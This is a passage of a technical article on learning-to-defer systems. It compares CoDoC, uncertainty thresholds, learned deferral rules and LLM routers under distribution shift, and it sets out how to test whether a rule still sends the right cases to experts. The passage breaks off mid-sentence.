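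When the expert is a person, label noise can mislead the deferral rule. If the recorded labels for some scans are wrong, a good radiologist will appear to be guessing on them. A rule that learns not to defer those scans may be fitting errors in the labels.

### CoDoC and the deferral band

A classifier's outputs give a post-hoc rule a lot of information about the kind of image when there are a hundred classes, but with two labels they amount to a single score, and the rule can only choose which scores to defer. CoDoC, the system that Dvijotham and colleagues built for medical screening, defers cases this way. It works with a classifier that nobody can modify, and for each past case it needs the classifier's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

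CoDoC uses these to estimate how much better the clinician does than the classifier at each score. The builder chooses how to weigh sensitivity, the share of diseased patients found, against specificity, the share of healthy patients cleared. The system defers in the band of scores where the clinician does better. A simpler method would try many bands and pick the one that performs best on past cases, but when data are few, many bands tie. CoDoC smooths the estimated advantage across neighbouring scores, so that it crosses zero at definite points, which set the edges of the band. In the tests by Dvijotham and colleagues, the two methods gave nearly identical results on large tuning sets, and smoothing did better on a small one.

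Their largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had cancer. CoDoC deferred to the standard British procedure, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Compared with using that procedure for everyone, CoDoC raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% without losing sensitivity, and cut the average number of readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred more often for women over 70, on whom the classifier performed worse. The classifier's score alone can therefore help identify where the expert is needed.

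Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial tuberculosis systems on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka. All five were more accurate than the radiologists. CoDoC still raised the specificity of three of them, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but did not improve the other two. To see whether a better band existed, the researchers allowed up to ten separate bands and fitted them directly to the test cases. Fitting to the test cases overstates the possible gain, yet they found almost none. A builder can run the same check on held-out data before paying for a deferral system. The check covers only rules that use the score, so a rule that also uses the image might still find cases where the radiologist is better.

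All of these workflows were simulations on old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The clinicians had not read the images as part of a deferral system.

### What happens when the scores shift

CoDoC's deferral band is a fixed range of scores, so it doesn't adjust when the scores shift. Suppose the band runs from 0.30 to 0.60 and a new scanner raises every score by 0.20. A scan that would have scored 0.45 and gone to the radiologist now scores 0.65, and the system calls it positive without a review. A healthy scan that would have scored 0.15 now scores 0.35 and goes to the radiologist, so the deferral rate might hardly change.

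Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on an American population that was new to the classifier, after re-tuning the band on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers. The classifier was less accurate there, but the combined system still beat both the classifier and the radiologists, with 55% fewer human readings. This supports local re-tuning but provides little evidence about using a band unchanged at a new site. They also report that CoDoC improved on both the classifier and the clinician after tuning on only 40 cases from a new site. At this site's cancer rate, about half of random samples of 40 would contain no cancer, so a hospital should not rely on 40 cases being enough.

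Local re-tuning may not be possible. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps classifiers' original decision thresholds when testing them on outside datasets, on the grounds that hospitals can rarely recalibrate a model from elsewhere.

In tasks with several steps, deferral can itself shift the uncertainty scores. *ReDAct* (2026) describes an agent in which a small language model hands uncertain actions to a larger one. Its designers set the deferral threshold on runs by the small model alone. But once the large model takes some of the steps, the small model faces different situations, and its scores change. The designers suggest setting the threshold during a warm-up run with deferral switched on.

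### How a classifier produces an uncertainty score

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* compares five ways to obtain a score for tasks with two labels. The simplest uses the softmax output s for the positive label:

u(x) = 1 − 2 · |s − 0.5|

An output of 0.5 gives the maximum uncertainty of 1, and an output of 0.95 gives 0.1. The other four methods make ten predictions for each image and use the variance of those predictions as the uncertainty score.

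- An ensemble consists of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points.
- Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and switches off a random 20% of the units in one layer each time it makes a prediction.
- SWAG records how a network's weights move during training, fits a bell-shaped distribution to them and draws ten sets of weights from it.
- A Bayesian neural network learns a mean and a spread for each weight instead of a single value, and also draws ten sets.

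The softmax score and the variance measure different things. If all ten predictions for a scan are 0.5, the softmax score is at its maximum and the variance is zero. If five are 0.9 and five are 0.1, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.16. A threshold on variance alone would not defer the first scan, even though every prediction gives even odds and a radiologist with the patient's history might well do better. The choice also depends on access, because a hospital with a locked classifier usually has only its single score and so can't use methods that need several predictions.

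### Why such a score might survive a shift

Networks in an ensemble tend to agree where the training data determined the answer. On unfamiliar inputs they may disagree, so the variance of their predictions should rise. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) treats high uncertainty on a completely different dataset as a test of a good method. A softmax score from a single network has no such mechanism and can stay high far from the training data. Ensembles can also fail, since networks with the same design and data can make the same mistake. Their disagreement also need not rise under concept shift, where the inputs look familiar. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues built a large benchmark of uncertainty methods under shift because they knew of no rigorous comparison on that scale.

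*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* gives another reason, which is that a rule trained to defer can learn shortcuts that work only on the training data. On the study's glaucoma images, one such rule mostly deferred diseased eyes, whether or not the classifier was wrong about them. An uncertainty score is trained without information about deferral, so there is no such shortcut to learn.

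The main objection, as in the melanoma example, is that the score ignores the expert. Even an uncertainty score that stays fully accurate after a shift estimates only b(x). If the new cases are as hard for the expert as for the classifier, the threshold will take up the expert's time with cases on which deferral gains nothing. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a rule to compare the cases that suit the classifier with those that suit the expert.

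### Whether a learned rule is worth its cost

The river study, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, compared deferral rules for one fixed classifier that predicts when water becomes too warm for salmon. The penalty was 100 units for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. On the river used for training, a confidence rule incurred 0.416 units per day, and a rule based on a learned estimate of the classifier's error risk incurred 0.567. Two post-hoc versions of the standard surrogate losses incurred 1.048 and 1.310, both more than reviewing every day would.

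The simulated reviewer in this comparison was always right, so a deferral rule could gain nothing by learning where the reviewer was strong. This favoured confidence-based deferral, as the theorem of Jitkrittum and colleagues would suggest. The ranking could reverse with a real reviewer whose skills are uneven.

Two other findings apply more widely. With these costs and a reviewer who makes no mistakes, review is worthwhile when the risk of error exceeds 1% on a day the classifier labels safe, but only when it exceeds 33% on a day it labels too warm. The two labels therefore need different uncertainty thresholds. Among 12 other classifiers the study tried, the learned risk estimate beat raw confidence on six, and so did a simple recalibration of the confidence that used the same data and took the predicted label into account. Most of the learned estimate's benefit thus seems to come from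 recalibration, which is much easier to do.

Neither approach transferred well to ten other river stations. The confidence rule did not have the lowest cost at any of them. Reviewing every day had the lowest cost at eight, again assuming a perfect reviewer, and one of the post-hoc rules did at the other two.

It makes sense to start with a recalibrated threshold and collect expert readings on a random sample that includes confident cases. If the expert's advantage over the classifier grows as the classifier's confidence falls, the threshold may be enough. If not, the builder can use the sample to train a post-hoc rule. Joint training makes most sense when the classifier must be small, the builder controls its training and expert readings are plentiful.

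| Condition | Joint training | Post-hoc rule | Uncertainty threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few expert readings | Poor fit | Works if the sample is representative, but can overfit | Needs none |
| Locked classifier | Impossible | Works from the classifier's outputs | Works from its score, usually without an ensemble |
| Classifier must be small | Can save its capacity for cases the expert finds hard | Cannot change the classifier | Cannot change the classifier |
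| Expert equally reliable on all cases | Little to gain in routing | Little to gain | Matches the optimal ranking if confidence ranks cases correctly |
| Expert is a specialist | Can learn the speciality | Can learn it if the rule's inputs reveal it | May defer the wrong cases |
| New deferral rate | Usually retrain everything | Often enough to move the cut-off | Move the threshold |
| New expert | New readings, then retrain everything | New readings on a sample, then refit the rule | No retraining, but the threshold may no longer suit the expert |
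| Scores shift at a new site | Retrain with local labels and readings | Re-tune with local labels and readings | Recalibrate with local labels |
| Kinds of case absent from training | No basis for the choice | No basis for the choice | Disagreement may rise, but the expert's accuracy is unknown |

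## Testing whether the rule still hands over the right cases

Only a test on data that differ from the training data can show whether a particular deferral rule still sends the expert the right cases. For every test case, whether the rule keeps or defers it, the tester needs the correct label, the classifier's answer and the expert's answer.

### Running the test

A random split of the available data cannot test for shift, because both parts contain the same mix of cases. The tester should hold out whole groups instead, such as one hospital, one type of scanner or the latest year. If there are several groups, each can take a turn as the test set. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) did this with families of language tasks in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, training on all but one family and testing on the one left out.

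1. Fix the classifier, the deferral rule and its threshold before looking at the held-out group.
2. Rank the held-out cases by the rule's score, then defer the top 5%, the top 10% and so on up to 100%. If the deferral cost is part of the training loss, train a separate rule at each of several costs.
3. Plot kept-case accuracy and system accuracy against the deferral rate.
4. Add the line for random deferral, which runs straight from the classifier's accuracy at 0% to the expert's accuracy at 100%.
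5. Repeat the test on unused cases from the training sources, and compare how far each system curve lies above its own random line.

Shifted cases may be harder for both the classifier and the expert, which can lower both curves even if the rule chooses cases as well as before. The last comparison therefore uses the distance from the random line.

Ranking the test cases in effect sets a new threshold for each deferral rate, which can hide a problem with the original one. If a new scanner raises every uncertainty score by the same amount, the ranking and the curve stay the same, but the original threshold will send more scans to the radiologist. The tester should also mark on the curve the deferral rate and accuracy that the original threshold gives.

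An oracle curve shows the most that any rule could gain. The oracle knows the outcomes in advance and first defers the cases that only the expert gets right. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) plots both random and oracle curves for systems in which a small language model passes some questions to a large one. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, recommend calculating the oracle before testing any rule. The oracle's gain in accuracy over always using the large model equals the share of questions that only the small model gets right. If that share is tiny, even a perfect rule would hardly improve on the large model's accuracy, though it could still save money. When the expert is a person with limited time, the oracle's accuracy at the deferral rate that person can handle is more useful.

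The test also needs enough deferred cases. Suppose a rule defers 200 of 1,000 cases, and only one of the classifier and the expert is right on 40% of those 200. The estimate of the expert's accuracy advantage on the deferred cases then has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is equivalent to 0.9 points of system accuracy over all 1,000 cases. The true uncertainty is larger if many cases come from the same patient or site, because errors on such cases tend to occur together.

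### Why kept-case accuracy is not enough

Many studies report only kept-case accuracy, which requires no expert answers. Let q be the deferral rate. Write b_all and e_all for the accuracy of the classifier and the expert on all cases, and b_def and e_def for their accuracy on the deferred ones. Then

kept-case accuracy = (b_all − q · b_def) / (1 − q)

system accuracy = b_all + q · (e_def − b_def)

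system accuracy under random deferral = b_all + q · (e_all − b_all)

The first formula does not include the expert's accuracy. Accuracy on the cases the classifier keeps rises whenever the classifier is less accurate on the deferred cases than on average, even if the expert is less accurate than the classifier on those deferred cases. A rule beats random deferral only if the expert's advantage over the classifier is larger on the deferred cases than across all cases.

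The three-region example shows how far the two measures can diverge when the expert is right on only 50% of region C. The expert again has time for a fifth of all cases.

| Cases deferred | Kept-case accuracy | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| A random 20% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| 20% of all cases, all from region C | 83.8% | 77.0% |
| All of region B | 80.0% | 81.6% |

Deferring from region C gives the highest kept-case accuracy but the lowest system accuracy. Kept-case accuracy can also fall when deferral improves the system. This happens with scans A and B from the earlier example, where the optimal rule defers the scan on which the classifier is more confident.

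Kept-case accuracy does show whether a rule can find the classifier's errors. To establish misrouting, the tester also needs the expert's answers.

### The glaucoma tests

The most direct comparison of learned rules and uncertainty thresholds under shift is *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, by Anna Wundram and Christian Baumgartner. They randomly split 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. They compared seven systems, each using a ResNet50 neural network. Two learned when to defer, one in a single stage and one in two stages. The other five deferred according to the uncertainty scores described earlier: softmax, an ensemble, SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian network.

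Wundram and Baumgartner scored the kept images by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on healthy eyes and the accuracy on eyes with glaucoma. Ordinary accuracy would be a poor measure here because calling every eye healthy would score about 97%. They trained each learned method ten times with different deferral costs and tried 200 thresholds for each uncertainty method.

On familiar images, both learned rules deferred images that the classifier got wrong when deferral rates were low. But performance on the kept images deteriorated once the deferral rate reached about 15% for one rule and 40% for the other. Because small changes in the cost produced large changes in the deferral rate, few of the trained models had high deferral rates. The two-stage rule was the one mentioned earlier that had learned a shortcut, deferring mostly diseased eyes.

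With softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network, balanced accuracy on the kept images rose as the system deferred more, but with Monte Carlo dropout it fell throughout. Most of the uncertainty methods' scores were bunched near zero, so a slight change in the threshold could make a system defer everything. Useful thresholds for the Bayesian network differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

To simulate a shift, the researchers added random noise or blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The training data already contained most natural image defects, so they judged that adding realistic ones would not make the images unfamiliar. Results were similar at all five levels. Blur did little harm, and most methods behaved much as they had on the clean images.

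Noise had a larger effect. The two-stage rule's balanced accuracy on kept images fell at every deferral rate, which means it tended to defer images the classifier had got right. Lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes led the one-stage method to defer less. Only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as intended. Across the corrupted images, SWAG gave the best results and Monte Carlo dropout the worst.

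The researchers also ran tests on photographs from a camera absent from the training data. The table compares the classifiers on the two sets of images, without deferral.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, familiar images | Balanced accuracy, new camera | Glaucoma found, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 73.5% | 50.8% | 4.2% |
| Softmax | 73.5% | 44.4% | 4.2% |
| SWAG | 76.6% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
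| Bayesian network | 67.4% | 54.1% | 16.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.6% | 55.2% | 29.2% |
| One-stage learned rule | 74.6% | 54.8% | 58.3% |
| Two-stage learned rule | 71.1% | 49.6% | 0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so every classifier was close to useless on the new camera. The researchers did not test deferral on these images because they considered such a test meaningless. Accuracy on the cases each system kept would have revealed little, since hardly any answers were reliable. But the researchers could still have measured how many images each system deferred at a threshold chosen on familiar data. If an ophthalmologist can read the new photographs, a good system should defer nearly all of them, and one that still deferred only 10% would be dangerous.

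### How much the glaucoma results prove

The results support the researchers' conclusion that uncertainty scores are a promising alternative to learned deferral, but they are weaker evidence that shift causes learned rules to defer the wrong cases. Both learned rules already did poorly on familiar images, so noise cannot fully explain their poor performance on noisy ones. The clearest change was in the two-stage rule, which found some of the classifier's errors at low deferral rates on clean images but at no deferral rate on noisy ones.

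No person's answers entered the study, either in training or in testing. Both training losses treat the expert as always right. For the two-stage rule, the loss on one image is

−log s(y | x) − β · log s(defer | x)

where β sets how readily the system defers. By the same calculation as for the surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag, the ideal share for label k is p(k | x) / (1 + β) and the ideal share for "defer" is β / (1 + β). The ideal rule therefore defers when the probability of the most likely label is below β. This is just a confidence threshold, so the two-stage rule had nothing to learn about the expert that a threshold would miss. The experiment compares two ways of finding the classifier's errors, and it leaves out the main advantage of learned deferral, which is that it can learn where a particular expert is strong.

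Without expert answers, even the two-stage rule's preference for glaucoma images is hard to judge, because a rule that does badly on the kept-case curve could still help patients. Suppose 300 of 10,000 images show glaucoma, and the classifier alone finds 132 of them and clears 98% of the healthy eyes, which is close to the two-stage model's real performance. A rule then defers 1,500 images, including 200 with glaucoma, of which the classifier would have found 120. The classifier finds only 12 of the 100 glaucoma images that remain, and balanced accuracy falls from 71% on all images to 55% on the kept ones. But if an ophthalmologist recognises 90% of the deferred glaucoma images, the whole system finds 192 cases, compared with about 153 if the 1,500 images were deferred at random.

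The comparison has other weaknesses. Each method came with its own trained classifier, so differences between the curves partly reflect differences between classifiers. Applying several deferral rules to one fixed classifier would avoid this. Each point on a learned rule's curve came from a separately trained model, so some of the reversals in deferral rate may be chance differences between training runs. The test set contained only about 300 glaucoma images, so once a rule has deferred most of them, balanced accuracy depends on a few dozen images. Finally, the researchers tested only two learned methods and one dataset, and they acknowledge both limits.

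### Density-ratio losses and tests with a model as the expert

Soen and colleagues plotted system accuracy over the full range of deferral rates. They could do this because their expert is a second neural network, which can easily answer every case. To train their own post-hoc rule, they first reweight the data in two ways, one emphasising cases the classifier handles well and the other cases the expert handles well. The rule learns to tell the two versions apart, which amounts to estimating the ratio of their densities at each input.

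In the simplest version, each training case gets a weight w_c of 1 if the classifier is right and exp(−1/γ) if it is wrong. A second weight w_e depends on the expert's answer in the same way. The setting γ controls how strongly errors count, and at the usual value of 0.5 the weight for an error is about 0.14. A small network then learns a score s(x) that minimises the average of

w_c · (s(x) − 1)² + w_e · (s(x) + 1)²

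Write W_c(x) and W_e(x) for the average weights among cases with input x. The best score is

s(x) = (W_c(x) − W_e(x)) / (W_c(x) + W_e(x))

The system defers the cases with the lowest scores. In the three-region example with an expert who is right on 80% of region C, the scores are 0.02 for A, −0.10 for B and −0.15 for C, so C goes to the expert first. A cut-off at zero matches the optimal rule when consultation is free. A builder can change the deferral rate without retraining by moving the cut-off.

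At other cut-offs, dividing by the total can distort the order in which cases go to the expert. Suppose the classifier is right on 20% of one kind of case and the expert on 30%, while on another kind the classifier is right on 80% and the expert on 95%. Deferring raises accuracy by 15 percentage points on the second kind and 10 on the first, but the first kind goes to the expert first because its score is lower (−0.12 against −0.07). Soen and colleagues mostly use smoother losses based on predicted probabilities, but they still divide by the total.

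The experiments by Soen and colleagues include "corrupted" datasets, but the corruption affects only the data used to train the classifier and the expert. The three versions use random labels, rare classes and a specialist expert, following tests by Jitkrittum and colleagues. The data used to train and test the deferral rule stayed clean. Soen and colleagues assume that these training and test data come from the same distribution, and warn that a shift could lower performance. The results therefore show how well rules work with flawed or specialised models, but provide no direct evidence about changed inputs.

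One test, on small photographs of skin lesions from the DermaMNIST dataset, shows why the line for random deferral matters. The expert had trained on every image from two of the seven classes and on a fifth of the images from the rest. It was less accurate than the classifier overall, so even random deferral lowered the system's accuracy.

| Deferral rate | Random deferral | Two-stage surrogate loss | Density-ratio loss |
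|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.8% | 76.0% | 75.7% |
| 15% | 75.4% | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| 25% | 75.1% | 74.1% | 76.5% |
| 50% | 74.2% | 73.5% | 76.1% |

The rule trained on the two-stage surrogate did worse than random deferral starting at a deferral rate of 15%. On the 2,005 test images, this meant only about 10 fewer correct answers at that rate and about 18 fewer at 25%. The rule misrouted cases even with no shift between its training and test data, so a tester who saw the same curve at a new hospital could not assume that the hospital was the cause.

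A deferral rule can beat random deferral and still be less accurate than the classifier alone. In a test like the one with the dog specialist described earlier, the classifier was right on 67.6% of images and the specialist on 43.1%. When 25% of images were deferred, the density-ratio rule was right on 66.5%, compared with 61.5% for random deferral. Only about 12% of the test images showed dogs, so more than half of the deferred images had to show something else. The tester should compare each curve with its own starting point, where nothing is deferred, as well as with the random line.

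### A real change of source in tissue images

One dataset in these experiments, PathMNIST, does contain a real shift, although Soen and colleagues do not discuss it. It consists of small images cut from slides of colorectal tissue. According to *MedMNIST v2*, which describes the collection, the test images come from a different clinical centre than the training and validation images. *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* reports that the training and validation images come from 86 slides held by two institutions in Germany, and the test images come from 25 slides collected for a separate study. One of the two institutions also stored the test slides, so the sources may differ less than two unrelated hospitals would.

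Soen and colleagues fitted their deferral rules on the validation images, so the test measures how well the rules transferred to the new slides. Several transferred well. With ordinary training data, the classifier alone classified about 85.0% of the test images correctly, and the larger network about 86.3%. A confidence threshold that deferred 25% of images reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 85.3% for random deferral. When the expert was a specialist in tumour tissue, the density-ratio rule also reached about 87% at the same deferral rate.

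In this specialist test, the rule that directly predicts the difference in correctness between the expert and the classifier never improved on the classifier's 85% accuracy at deferral rates up to 25%. Soen and colleagues suggest that overfitting may be the cause. They did not report a curve for unused images from the original 86 slides, which would help show whether the change of source contributed.

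The 7,180 test images also come from only 25 slides, so they provide less evidence than 7,180 independent images would. Soen and colleagues report standard deviations over repeated training of the deferral rule, with the classifier, the expert and the test images unchanged. These do not measure how much the results would vary with 25 other slides.

Few other tests of deferral use a real shift. The river study did, but it assumed a perfect reviewer, and CoDoC's designers re-tuned their system before testing it on American mammograms. The literature largely lacks tests that apply a trained rule unchanged at a new hospital or in a later year and score it using the answers of the people who work there.

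### Tests with language models

Tests on unfamiliar cases are more common for language models, because running a second model on every question is much cheaper than asking a second doctor. In these tests, a router chooses between a small and a large model or among several models, and the unfamiliar cases usually come from a new type of task.

Torti and colleagues studied a simple router that finds the 100 past questions closest in meaning to each new one and chooses the model that did best on them, after subtracting a penalty for cost. On familiar tasks, more than 95% of those neighbours came from the same family of tasks as the new question. When the researchers removed that family from training, most of the neighbours came from a single other family, which was rarely the one whose results best predicted which model to use.

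The router then did no better than always using the model with the best average record in training. On RouterBench, a collection of 34,771 questions, the router scored 0.6615 and that model scored 0.6618. On a second collection, SPROUT, they scored 0.7529 and 0.7575. The score is average performance minus the cost penalty, averaged over 13 penalty levels.

The failure came largely from how the router measured similarity. When Torti and colleagues instead compared questions by their representations inside a language model, the same router scored 0.7007 and 0.7731. Another learned router, based on linear regression, beat the best single model on both collections even with the original measure, so learned rules do not always fail on new tasks.

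Other results are also mixed. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested routers on three tasks absent from their training. Two earlier routers averaged 44.6% and 52.5%, while always using the largest model gave 64.5%, though at a much higher cost. The paper's own router, which learns only from the results of the models it chose, reached 66.1%. *ICL-Router* (2025) reports a smaller loss on unfamiliar tasks, where its router beat random choice by 17.0 percentage points, compared with 18.4 on familiar ones.

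Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, point out that system accuracy can make a poor router look good if the large model is strong. They instead use AUROC, the probability that the router scores a random question the small model gets wrong higher than a random one it gets right. Chance is 50%. On unfamiliar domains, AUROC fell from 59.5% to 55.2% for a router based on text similarity, and from 68.7% to 65.5% for one that uses the small model's internal activity. Part of the fall may reflect harder test questions, because AUROC also fell, from 57.3% to 54.8%, for semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers disagree in meaning and needs no training on past routing.

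This use of AUROC has the same weakness as kept-case accuracy, because it ignores whether the large model would do better. Pishehvar and colleagues separate whether the small model fails from whether the large model would correct it. The small model tends to fail more often as problems get harder, but passing a problem to the large model helps most at medium difficulty, since both models solve the easiest problems and fail on the hardest. On a set of school mathematics problems, the number of steps in the solution predicted whether the large model would correct the small one with an AUROC of only 52.2%.

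They also recommend comparing every router with a simple measure of difficulty. On invented arithmetic problems, semantic entropy seemed to work well, but a rule using only the number of digits and operations did equally well. On the school problems, semantic entropy passed this check and improved accuracy by up to nine points over random deferral at the same cost. Someone testing a medical router could make a similar comparison using image sharpness or the patient's age.

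This check can also predict failure on new data. One of their methods looked up the results of similar past questions and reached an AUROC of 90.8% on the arithmetic problems, where similarly worded questions were almost always similarly difficult. The researchers predicted that the method would fail on a dataset without that regularity, and its AUROC there was 51.8%.

Uncertainty thresholds may be easier to transfer. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (2025) examined more than 1,500 combinations of models, datasets and methods, and found that the distribution of uncertainty scores depended more on the small model and the scoring method than on the dataset. A threshold might therefore give a similar deferral rate on a new dataset. Routing could still get worse, because a score can keep the same distribution while becoming less accurate at identifying errors.

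Routers can be weak even without a shift. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared methods on 21 datasets and 33 models and found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

### Signs of failure

Each of the following patterns is a reason to investigate, but most have more than one possible cause.

| Pattern | Another possible cause | What to check next |
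|---|---|---|
| Kept-case accuracy falls as the system defers more | The expert is especially good on cases the classifier also handles well | System accuracy against the random line |
| System accuracy falls as the system defers more | The expert is less accurate overall, so the random line falls too | The expert's advantage on deferred cases against the advantage on all cases |
| The system curve lies below the random line | Chance, if there are few deferred cases | Resample by patient or site, then test on a second held-out group |
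| The system defers less when deferral becomes cheaper | Chance differences between training runs | Train several rules at each cost |
| Most deferred cases belong to one class | The expert's advantage is largest on that class | Within the class, the accuracy of classifier and expert on deferred and kept cases |
| A tiny change in threshold greatly changes the deferral rate | Many cases have identical scores because of rounding | The spread of unrounded scores on recent cases |
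| The classifier is near chance on new cases but the system still keeps most of them | The expert is no better on those cases | Expert answers on a random sample of the kept cases |

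## Measuring whether experts do better on unfamiliar cases

Letting the model decide unfamiliar cases is a mistake only if the expert would do better on them. The usual argument for deferring such cases is that people adapt to new situations better than models do. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* makes this argument and cites earlier work in which people outperformed algorithms at pricing individual quotes with unusual features. A team can measure whether the argument holds for a particular expert and kind of case.

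Write N for a group of unfamiliar cases, such as all the scans from a new scanner. Let e_N be the expert's accuracy on that group and b_N the classifier's. By the break-even rule from the river study, with a consultation cost c added, deferring the whole group is worthwhile when

e_N − b_N > c

The left-hand side is the expert's advantage on N.

### Why average accuracy misleads

An expert's average accuracy is a poor measure of their accuracy on rare cases. If 5% of the scans a radiologist has read are unfamiliar, a drop in accuracy on those scans from 90% to 60% lowers the radiologist's average accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

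Deferral also changes which cases the expert sees. Deferred cases tend to be harder than the full caseload, and they may contain a different mix of diagnoses. Suppose a certain shadow is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If 10% of all patients have pneumonia, a scan with the shadow has a 25% chance of showing the disease, and the best answer is "clear". If 40% of the deferred patients have pneumonia and the shadow is as informative as before, the chance is 67%. A radiologist who reads deferred scans as if they came from the full caseload will call those with the shadow clear and be wrong two times in three. After some weeks the radiologist may adjust to the new mix. Either way, accuracy on the full caseload does not reliably predict accuracy on the deferred cases. There seems to be little direct evidence on how large this effect is in practice.

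### People and models answering separately

The simplest comparison has people and a model answer the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) made this comparison on three tasks in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. Two tasks were to predict from criminal records whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The third was to choose a person's profession from five options after reading a short online biography. Liu and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and on biographies of at least 281 characters, then used younger defendants and shorter biographies as the unfamiliar cases. For each task, 216 online workers judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases without help from the classifier.

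| Task | People, familiar | Classifier, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Classifier, unfamiliar | People's advantage, familiar | People's advantage, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% | −7.5 | +0.9 |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% | −5.5 | −1.6 |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% | −20.6 | −8.2 |

On the unfamiliar cases, people did better relative to the classifier in all three tasks, but they were more accurate than it in only one, and the difference was not statistically significant. In both tasks about defendants, people became less accurate on these cases, but the classifier's accuracy fell more. Guessing would score 50% in those tasks, so deferring the younger defendants to people would have replaced one near-guess with another. People identified professions more accurately when the biographies were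 short, but the classifier was still about 8 points more accurate.

These figures probably exaggerate how much people's accuracy improves relative to the classifier's in an ordinary shift. Liu, Lai and Tan chose the age and length limits that reduced the classifier's accuracy most, and then picked, from five random samples, the one with the largest gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases. The participants weren't judges, whose accuracy could be higher or lower.

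For years people recognised objects in noisy or blurred photographs better than neural networks did, but that has changed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. The people gave 85,120 answers, each time choosing one of 16 categories such as chair or dog. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets, and the size of a model's training set made the biggest difference. In most of the tests, however, people saw each image for only a fifth of a second before a masking pattern replaced it, whereas a radiologist can look for much longer.

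In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) questioned whether blur and noise were still unfamiliar to models trained on pictures from the web, since they easily found similar defects in LAION, a large collection of such pictures. They therefore invented six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They collected 11,400 answers from nineteen students, who had 2.5 seconds per image, and tested 58 models on the same kinds of images. The best models matched or beat the best students.

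So people are no longer better than the strongest models at recognising objects in strange images, though they may still be better than the classifier in a particular hospital. Accuracy on LAION-C varied widely even among nine models trained on web-scale data, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. A classifier trained on 100,000 photographs from one type of eye camera has learned from far less varied images than any of them. The human task also differs, because the students were naming everyday objects, which takes no special training.

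Whether people do better than models also depends on the type and severity of the change. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the answers that Geirhos and colleagues had collected, covering 65 combinations of distortion and severity. People's accuracy differed significantly from their accuracy on clean images in 58 of the 65, and in 11 it was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Models were usually more accurate than people on undistorted or barely distorted images, but people often did better when heavy blurring had removed the fine detail. With two other distortions, the ranking at moderate severity mostly stayed the same at high severity.

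People also identify some distortions much less accurately than others. *DistortBench* (2026) asked three people to name the distortion in each of 256 images, which is a different skill from recognising the object. Their majority answer was always right for Gaussian blur, but was right only 37.5% of the time for white noise and 25% for excessive colour saturation. Each percentage comes from only a handful of images. The blur result was seven out of seven, which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 59%.

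### Equal accuracy with different errors

When the expert and the classifier are equally accurate on unfamiliar cases, deferring all of them gains nothing. Deferring some of them can still help if the two make different mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues measure this with error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here is the share of cases that both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share for two independent decision-makers with the same accuracies. A value of 1 means that both fail on exactly the same cases, and 0 means that their errors overlap as much as chance would produce.

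Suppose the expert and the classifier are each right on 80% of unfamiliar scans. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If κ is 0, at least one is right on 96%, so an ideal deferral rule could raise accuracy from 80% to 96%. If κ is 0.5, the rule could raise accuracy to at most 88%.

Geirhos and colleagues found that people and models made substantially different errors even where the models had caught up in accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that two people generally failed on the same images more consistently than a person and a model did. These differences in errors are a better argument for deferral than any general human superiority, but they make the deferral rule's task harder because it must find the particular cases where the expert is right and the classifier is wrong. The rule has little basis for doing so on unfamiliar inputs.

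### When the expert sees the model's answer

Many systems show the expert the classifier's answer on deferred cases. The expert's accuracy then depends on that answer:

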